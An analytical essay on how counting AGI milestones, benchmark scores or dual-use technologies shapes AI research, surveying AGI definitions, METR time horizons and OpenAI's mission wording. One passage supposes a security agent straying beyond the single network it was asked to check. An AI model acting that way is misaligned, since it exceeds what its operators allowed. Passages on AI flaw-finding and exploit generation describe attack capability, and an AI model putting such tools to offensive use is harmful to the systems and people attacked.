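# How the choice of unit of progress shapes what AI researchers think they are building

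## Capability milestones and differentiated technologies as units of progress

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) don't agree on a unit of progress, which is whatever they count when they say the field has advanced. Some count the levels of ability that AI systems have reached, and ask above all whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Others count points on tests, or the tools that research has produced and how those tools change the risks people face. The choice of unit matters if it changes what researchers work on, where money goes or when developers take precautions. It is less clear whether it has any of these effects than people on either side of the argument tend to assume.

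Suppose a company's old AI model found 20 of the 100 flaws that testers had planted in a set of programs, and its new model finds 60. Three people could each describe the new model correctly in a different way. A manager who tracks progress toward AGI writes "not yet reached", the same entry as last year, because the model still fails at many things that office workers do easily. An engineer writes "60, up from 20". A security specialist makes two entries, one for a tool that an attacker can use to find a way into a hospital's computers before the hospital knows about it, and one for a tool that the hospital can use to find and close the same hole.

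Their notes concern a single capability, which is something an AI system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. The manager counts capability milestones, which are levels of ability treated as events that have either happened or not. The engineer keeps a continuous score, which can rise gradually without any particular value marking an event. The score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. A score becomes a milestone when someone picks a number and calls it "expert level". The specialist counts differentiated technologies, naming each by its function and judging it by its own effect on particular risks.

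In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to find flaws. The skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Other developers' models have similar skills. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a major flaw in code that much of the web relies on. Attackers have noticed these skills too. According to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026), Google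 discovered an AI framework that reads security fixes and generates attacks from them, which puts anyone slow to install the fixes at risk.

Such a capability is usually called dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both protection and harm. The best reason to count two technologies when one model supplies both tools is that the tools can spread at different speeds and reach different people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers have no such worry. Developers can also widen the difference by controlling access. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Since October 2026 it has given vetted security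 professionals three tiers of access to its models with fewer automatic blocks. So the specialist cannot fill in the two entries by testing the model. She has to find out who has it, what they are allowed to do with it and how quickly hospitals install fixes, which takes longer than running a benchmark.

Benchmarks also favour some capabilities over others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can build a working attack, and only one is explicitly about defence. An engineer who relied on the index would therefore be tracking mostly attack skills, perhaps without knowing it. Finding flaws in source code is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for it on which the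 best models still had room to improve, so it used the flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. Serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

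Both the engineer and the manager would miss some improvements. The company can run its model as an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. The agent reads the code, tries an input, notices a crash, writes a fix and tests it. How well it does this depends on its capability, but whether it keeps to the one network the hospital asked it to check is a matter of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A better-aligned agent might still score 60 and fall short of AGI, but the improvement would matter a great deal to the hospital.

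### Four effects a unit could have

A unit of progress could affect what people believe they are building. Two programmers may write the same code, one thinking of it as a step toward a general mind and the other as a scanner for hospitals. People who share a unit may also believe they are building different things. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an "illusion of consensus", in which the familiar term gives a false impression that researchers agree on their goals. Colleagues may all record AGI as "not yet reached" and mean different things by it.

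People can come to see a project differently without changing what they work on, but the three notebooks do suggest different plans. If the engineer's promotion depends on the score, she has a reason to train the model on problems like the hundred on the test and neglect work that earns no points, such as writing patches that a program's maintainers will accept. The manager would assign people to whatever the model still cannot do, and would care little about another 20 flaws. The specialist might decide that the hospital already has more reported flaws than it can handle, and spend the year checking and repairing them.

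Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field spread computing power more evenly over many goals and approaches instead of investing most of it in the pursuit of AGI. This advice makes most sense if the goal is what attracts the computing power, which is disputed. Published sums can mislead readers about a company's priorities. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the use of its own model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Those figures give some indication of its support for a defensive tool, but judging its priorities would also require knowing what it spent over the same months on making its next model more capable in general.

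The choice of unit could also determine when people take safety measures. A company that planned to tighten security on reaching AGI would do nothing about the flaw-finder. A company with a rule about this specific ability, such as no public release above a score of 50, would act at once. Bengio and colleagues describe several developers that tie safeguards to levels of dangerous ability in roughly this way. The specialist would want to know how many hospitals had fixed their security flaws, so her answer could change from month to month while the model stayed the same.

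### When a shift in priorities is a distortion

Critics often complain that milestone goals distort research. The complaint is worth testing only if "distortion" means more than a change the critic dislikes, so here it means a shift in priorities that the unit of progress causes and that people would reject given their own stated aims.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a long European holiday with friends. The couple would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps for their fitness trackers, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to rank steps so high. If they had travelled to Europe to get fit, the same walks would have been a success. Nguyen sets aside cases where people choose a simple measure as a stand-in for what they value, monitor it and adjust it when it misleads them.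 Most sensible use of benchmarks is presumably like that.

Suppose the software company adopts the engineer's score and, within the year, moves most of its security staff from writing patches to building attacks, though its stated aim is safer software. Before calling this shift a distortion, one has to rule out two other possibilities. Perhaps a large customer had started paying for simulated attacks and the company would have moved the staff anyway. Or perhaps the staff would defend the move on reflection, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and saves defenders a lot of checking. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at building attacks.

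The test is also narrower than some critics would like. If a company's declared aim is to reach AGI first, it does not distort its priorities by putting all its resources into AGI, however much others suffer as a result. People can object that the aim is bad, and much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say is an objection of that kind, but it needs a different argument, about what the field ought to want.

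A company's stated goals are weak evidence of what caused its decisions. A mission statement is written for an audience such as investors, recruits or regulators, and may come after the decisions it seems to explain. Even if the statement came first, the founders' interests may have produced both it and the decisions. Stronger evidence would be a project that a company dropped when it changed its unit of progress but not its budget, hardware or customers. Records from the time would also help if they showed managers rejecting a promising option because it did not count toward the goal. In the Glasswing case, Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model's release deserves less trust than the fact that it did so, even though the reason is probably sincere.

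### Whether the goal or the opportunity comes first

The computer scientist Pei Wang makes the most direct argument that the unit of progress shapes the work. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) argues that a definition of intelligence influences the path of research because it sets the objective, which makes it "the cornerstone of a research paradigm". He means a working definition, which a research team adopts to say what it is trying to build, rather than a dictionary definition, which sums up how people already use the word. Different working definitions can lead to incompatible designs. A team that defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems will count the jump from 20 flaws to 60 as progress. Wang defines it as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, so he would want to know how the system copes with problems that nobody prepared it for,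 and he might find no progress at all.

The argument is persuasive about what follows logically from a definition, but less so about what motivates researchers. Wang holds that everyone who claims to do AI has a working definition, even if it shows only in their choice of goal, approach and evaluation standard. But if we infer a team's definition from its choices, we cannot then use the definition to explain them. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, build on Wang and argue that the way a company frames AGI shapes what observers measure, what the company prioritizes and which problems it can defer. Comparing companies' wordings shows what each wants its readers to focus on, but we would need different evidence to show that the wording changed a budget.

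Funding and technical opportunity may instead determine what researchers work on, with researchers then stating a goal to match. The field's early history gives this some support. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recalls that the workshop proposal in which John McCarthy coined the field's name was meant to secure funding and did not attempt to define intelligence. Researchers then chose specific abilities, such as reasoning or the use of language, and each programme judged progress largely by its own standards. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) is harsher, claiming that because AI researchers lack a shared paradigm, they define their questions to be exactly those that their methods can attack.

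Wang's account of later decades supports the same conclusion. Several grand projects missed their declared goals, doubt spread, and a lean period known as the "AI winter" followed. The mainstream then turned to practical problems and single cognitive functions, partly, Wang says, to survive. General intelligence became taboo, and the success of deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, helped make it respectable again. On this account, the goal's respectability rose and fell with the success of the techniques. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this general pattern the "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt goals that lack good support on the merits. They compare it to Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because suitable parallel hardware had become available.

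Project Glasswing is a small recent example of a goal that followed from an ability. Anthropic discovered that Mythos Preview could find software flaws, although it had not trained the model to do so, and then set up a programme to secure the world's critical software.

Both accounts can be partly true. A stated goal can bring in money, as McCarthy presumably hoped, and the money can then pay for work that would not otherwise have happened. The accounts lead to different predictions when the unit and the money favour different work. Suppose the hospital stops paying for patches. If the software company keeps writing them at a loss for a while because it counts closed holes, the unit has influenced its work. If it drops the patches and later publishes a new mission statement, the change came from the money.

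## How definitions of AGI turn abilities into a threshold

The manager who writes "not yet reached" beside AGI every year has to settle four things before the entry means anything: which abilities count, whose performance the system has to match, how to combine its strong and weak results, and how good the combined result has to be. The best-known definitions of AGI differ on all four, and most leave at least one open.

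*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the first use of the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation that needs it. Shane Legg independently came up with the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg, now at Google DeepMind, has since co-written three of the proposals described below, and those three differ on whether human performance belongs in the definition.

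### Universal intelligence and learning efficiency

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit any machine, however unlike a person. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

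The agent, π (pi), receives observations and rewards and chooses an action each turn. An environment, μ (mu), is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game or a maze. *V* is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. *E* is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer program could describe. *K*(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit. The sum of the weighted rewards is Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

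The weights reward a preference for simple explanations. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard that preference as part of intelligence, so they make simple environments count for more. Suppose that chess takes 20 bits to describe and a guessing game takes 3 (real figures would be larger). A program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else scores less than a millionth of a point. A beginner that collects half the reward in the guessing game scores a sixteenth of a point, about 65,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and rank Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

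Legg and Hutter's definition includes no human comparison and no threshold. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score, and they are unsure how well a person would do. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) counts the continuous scale as an advantage over the pass-or-fail Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a person in conversation, because the scale can register partial progress. But nobody can calculate a real system's score, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, in general.

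The formula also depends on the choice of "reference machine" that runs the programs, because the length of the shortest program varies with the machine, much as the length of a text varies with the language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine alters *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, and by few bits if both machines are reasonable. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the choice can still greatly affect the score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that someone free to pick the machine could make almost the whole score depend on a single environment. One possible remedy is to require the reference machine with the fewest states, but that is also a convention.

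François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. As Fletcher and Vu Khan summarise his 2019 paper, a developer can raise a system's score on a task with enough data or narrow tuning, so a high score may be little evidence of how the system would handle anything else. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two systems with similar prior knowledge might both learn to win 80% of their games at a newly invented card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. A performance test would rate them equal, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is far more intelligent.

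Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use unfamiliar puzzles that ordinary people find easy. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) presents both the objection that these may mostly test a talent for puzzles of that type and the defenders' answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Chollet's expectation that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create benchmarks that are easy for people and impossible for AI. This threshold depends on the ingenuity of test designers, and nobody could be sure that AI had reached it, because someone might still devise such a benchmark.

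### Economic value and DeepMind's levels

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because the effect on work is a large part of why people care whether AGI arrives. But Fletcher and Vu Khan ask whether "humans" means the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition doesn't specify how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may have or what it may cost.

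Even "most" needs a counting rule. If an economy had ten equally large occupations, and a system outperformed people in the six worst-paid ones, which together earned a third of all wages, it would outperform people in most occupations but at only a third of the work by value. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe a rule specified by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer tries it out and hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

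"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, raises two objections to the economic approach. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market value. And a system might be able to do a job but create no value because the law or its customers won't allow it to. This second problem would be even worse under the $100 billion profit test reported from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The paper would count what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

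One definition of AGI replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates systems on generality, either narrow or general, and on performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one the 90th. Above these are a level at the 99th percentile and a "Superhuman" level that exceeds everyone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). Because the percentiles cover only people who have the skill, a chess program that matched the median club player would rate only as Competent, even though it would beat nearly all adults.

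An AI reaches a level as a general system only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at some tasks cannot make up for weakness at others. A system that was superhuman at 40 tasks out of 100 and Emerging at the other 60 would be rated an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT and its rivals this rating in September 2023, although they thought these models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. The rating was approximate because nobody had built a standard set of tasks for the grid. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels of generality instead.

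Morris and colleagues use the grid to compare other definitions of AGI. They place the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the Emerging level, and OpenAI's definition at the 99th-percentile level. Several older definitions, including Legg's informal one, best fit the Competent level. People have therefore used "AGI" for at least three different levels, so two people could agree on everything a particular system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

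### Two ways to score ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this something people can score, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of work on intelligence tests. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and give each a tenth of the total score. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), which newer models have since overtaken.

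| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
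| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

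The total rose by 30 points in about two years. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, so someone who cared only about written work would have seen a smaller improvement. Long-term storage stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one choice among many. They also concede that different graders could arrive at different scores, because they specify tasks for people to assess by hand rather than a fixed set of questions. Their threshold of 100% is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A deaf professor, for example, would lose most of the points for auditory processing. They describe a full score as the mark of a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension.

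Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also settle on ten abilities, which they call faculties, but their list is different. Eight are building blocks:

- perception, or taking in sensory information
- generation, which covers producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning from experience, study or instruction
- memory, both storing and retrieving
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
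- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Mathematics has a tenth of the marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme but no faculty of its own in Burnell and colleagues' list, while attention and metacognition gain one each. Memory, which takes up three of the ten domains in the first scheme, is a single faculty in the second. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, though they would still measure it.

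The proposed test has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties. They use private questions that the system cannot have met in training, and an independent party checks the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the share of those people that the system beats in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty around each.

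Burnell and colleagues describe a few possible profiles of results across the ten faculties, but they do not add the results together or say which profile counts as AGI. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Scoring above the median in all ten is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do it. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the true share would be larger, but many capable people would still fall short.

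Anyone who tried to draw a full profile when the framework came out in March 2026 would have had to leave half of it blank. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where existing tests were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

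### A system with nine abilities out of ten

How a definition combines results matters most when a system's abilities are very uneven. A system could score full marks in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains and zero in long-term memory storage. It could follow a long conversation, prove theorems and compose music, but it would remember nothing from the day before.

Under equal weights, a system that scores 10 out of 10 in nine domains but 0 in memory earns 90%. A second system that scores 8 out of 10 in all ten domains earns 80%, so the first looks closer to AGI. A rule that requires at least 5 out of 10 in every domain reverses that ranking, because the first system fails on memory while the second passes.

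Hendrycks and colleagues discuss nearly the same case. They write that a system with 90% overall and no long-term storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. That comparison, if right, is an argument against adding up the scores, because a sum lets strong parts compensate for weak ones.

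Under DeepMind's levels, nine domains out of ten might well cover "most cognitive tasks". But the general column of the grid includes learning new skills, and a judge could reasonably deny that a system learns new skills if it forgets everything overnight. On Burnell and colleagues' list, the same defect would probably make the system fall short on two faculties, memory and learning.

Under OpenAI's economic definition, the system might or might not count as AGI. Much paid work comes in pieces that a worker can finish in one sitting, such as translating a contract or reading a scan. An employer could also have the system write notes each evening and read them the next morning. If most valuable work can be reorganised like this at a reasonable cost, the system could outperform people at it and count as AGI. It would not count if the value of the work depends mainly on what people learn over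 years, such as which supplier is always late or why the last redesign went wrong. The answer depends on how employers organise work, so the same system could count as AGI in one economy but not in another.

The notebook complicates the other measures too. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a weakness without removing it, and they argue that adding more text to working memory will not be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so a system whose developer builds in the notebook might well score respectably on memory. They accept that this is awkward, since by the same logic a person becomes more intelligent by using a calculator.

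Whether a system counts as AGI is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, and they note that such strategically important systems may arrive before or after AGI. A system that cannot remember last week might be one, because an attack that takes an afternoon does not require long-term memory.

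### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on a continuous scale that has no AGI line. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains the calculation in three steps. Researchers record how long people take over various tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and read off the length at which that chance is 50%. The falling curve can take this form:

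$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply the chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

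Two people can agree on every measurement and on the trend, and still disagree about when AI will reach "human-level", because one has a month's work in mind and the other a year's. Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 27 hours and that horizons double every 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is roughly 160 hours, which the model would reach after about 2.6 doublings, or 9 months. A year of work is roughly 2,000 hours, which would take about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, so the two dates would be 13 months apart. This calculation assumes a curve and does not predict how fast real systems will improve.

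The system improves gradually as it crosses either line, although defining a milestone makes the crossing newsworthy. If we set β so that the horizon for 80% success is a fifth of the horizon for 50% success, roughly the ratio METR found in 2025, the system would succeed at 46% of 160-hour tasks a month before the first crossing and 54% a month after it.

In METR's data, the length of a time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The required success rate affects the length of the horizons even more.

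| Starting point | Time to a 160-hour task | Time to a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---:|---:|
| 27 hours at 50% success | 9 months | 22 months |
| Horizon really 2.3 times longer | 5 months | 18 months |
| Horizon really 2.3 times shorter | 14 months | 27 months |
| 80% success, with a horizon 5 times shorter | 18 months | 31 months |

The 80% horizons in the bottom row deserve some caution. METR (2026) warns that they are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task.

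A continuous measure also depends on the choice of tasks, and METR's are largely software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when METR tried tasks that call for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because companies' daily work is messier than a test, but one this large makes it unwise to assume that a time horizon applies to any job someone might give a model.

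### Whether AGI has a shared meaning

Researchers set the threshold for AGI in so many ways that some doubt the term has a single meaning. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by their "unit of achievement", which might be task performance, economic substitution, a place on a grid of capabilities, a psychometric profile or efficiency at learning. On this view, the definitions measure different quantities rather than estimating the same one with different degrees of error, so more evidence about what AI systems can do will not make them agree.

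To demonstrate this, Aguilera Briones takes an invented but familiar claim, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and judges it on evidence from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on task performance can support the claim if the tasks are broad enough. Under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing labour across the economy. DeepMind's grid placed the systems it covered below Competent, and neither Hendrycks and colleagues' profile nor Chollet's approach supports the claim. Much of the claim's persuasive force comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require AI to match that adult in all ten domains. Aguilera Briones admits that the demonstration is limited because one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did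 the scoring.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the term AGI not only causes confusion but also creates an illusion of consensus that stops researchers from arguing openly about what they want. They think disagreement can be useful as long as everyone knows it is going on. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and arguing about this can help those concepts adapt to new circumstances.

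They also warn against "presuming value-neutrality", which means presenting a goal as purely technical when it rests on political, social or ethical judgements. Universal intelligence is one of their examples. Its formula assumes that simple environments should count for more and that a reward signal can represent any goal worth having, though it looks free of opinion. The criticism applies less to Hendrycks and colleagues, who say openly that their weights are a choice, although a reader who sees only "57%" will not know that hearing received a tenth of the weight and working with one's hands received none.

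A third trap, "generality debt", arises when developers rely on a tool's flexibility instead of deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare it to technical debt in programming, where a shortcut today means more work later. A company selling a general assistant to hospitals may never settle whether doctors should use it to draft letters or to check prescriptions, and so may test it properly for neither. The word "general" makes it easier to put off such decisions because it has many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn any task, and its performance on data unlike its training data. It is plausible, then, that vague goals allow people to postpone hard questions, but this does not establish how often they do so, or whether they would answer the questions sooner without the word AGI.

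The disagreement is also largely confined to systems that are excellent at some things and poor at others. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator is AGI, and nearly everyone would accept a system that got full marks in every domain, learned new games as fast as a person and did most paid work better than people. But every model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was excellent in some areas and poor in others.

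If existing definitions are vague or contradictory, an obvious response is to write better ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this response seriously, and their main example is "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues. "Levels of AGI" separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, which makes a false consensus less likely. Its levels resemble the standard levels of driving automation. If society agreed on such levels and on the risks that matter at each one, the values behind them would be visible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps they describe.

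Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still reject the reply, for three reasons. First, people who want AGI as a guiding goal often want it because it gives the whole field a single grand vision, and even a well-defined single vision conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" have cultural associations that careful researchers cannot remove. They seem to suggest benefits for every need, and people who want more money or power can exploit that. Third, they think that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, because pursuing AGI tends to shift attention from people to the technology.

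The point about cultural weight seems to me the hardest to answer with a better definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise readers to look at the whole profile because a total can mislead, but their abstract gives the totals, 27% and 57%, which are the easiest figures to repeat. The objection about a single vision is weaker against a framework like Burnell and colleagues', which reports ten results separately and would let one team work on memory while another worked on social cognition, though all ten results still describe one system that is supposed to have all the abilities.

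A better definition may still help someone with a particular decision to make. Aguilera Briones distinguishes several purposes a definition could serve. Two companies that attach legal rights to the arrival of AGI need a rule, fixed in advance, that independent judges would apply in the same way. A forecaster needs something that follows a measurable trend, as METR's time horizon does. A regulator who wants to trigger precautions early should be willing to accept some false alarms, which would be intolerable in the companies' contract. For the forgetful system, the companies would have to know whether 90% was enough, while the regulator could act on the system's skill at breaking into computers without deciding whether it was AGI.

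## What AI companies' mission statements and contracts name as the goal

OpenAI's stated goal is AGI, and for almost seven years its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, also depended on AGI. The goal has been less constant than OpenAI suggests. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) told a court that its "one mission" since its founding in December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. But OpenAI did not use the term AGI in the mission statements in its annual nonprofit tax filings until the filing for 2024.

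### How OpenAI's mission changed

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the programmer Willison (2026), compares the wording in OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024. The statement has some legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption. In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly as part of a larger community.

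OpenAI dropped the sentence about community and openness from its mission statement in 2018. In 2021 it replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and made building it the mission. In 2022 it added "safely", making the mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, shortened the mission to ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

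The removal of "safely" attracted attention, and some of the reporting was careless. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier filing had included the word, but Gioino's own list of the wordings has it only for 2022 and 2023, though all the wordings before 2022 mentioned "safe AI technology". The list also contains six wordings, which makes five changes rather than the six in the title.

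OpenAI had already used the new sentence in its Charter of April 2018, the public statement of principles that also defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. "Safely" was missing from the mission sentence there too, although in the next sentence OpenAI promised to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Elsewhere in the 2024 filing, OpenAI still described its work as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". So the deletion is poor evidence that OpenAI came to care less about safety in 2025. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, thinks OpenAI is putting profit first, but his argument about accountability is better. Gioino reports that Ebrahim expects it will be hard to hold the boards of the nonprofit and the company responsible for safety when neither organization has safety in its mission.

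The change of verb from "build" to "ensure" may matter more than the missing adverb. From 2021 to 2023 the mission was to build general-purpose AI, so OpenAI would have failed if it had not built any. Now the mission is to ensure that AGI has a certain effect, and another company could build it. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. If AGI never arrives, it isn't clear that OpenAI will have failed. OpenAI also added the term to its tax filing at an odd time. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only three months before signing the filing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

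In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) kept the mission sentence and added five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *Their principles*, the newsletter writer caput counted 12 uses of "AGI" in the Charter and two in the new text, and concluded that OpenAI had downgraded the goal to a footnote. The counts are right, and because the new text is more than twice as long, the term's frequency fell even more than its count. But one of the two remaining uses is in a prominent place, the mission sentence. Altman also writes about "superintelligence" and "truly general AI", which a count of "AGI" leaves out.

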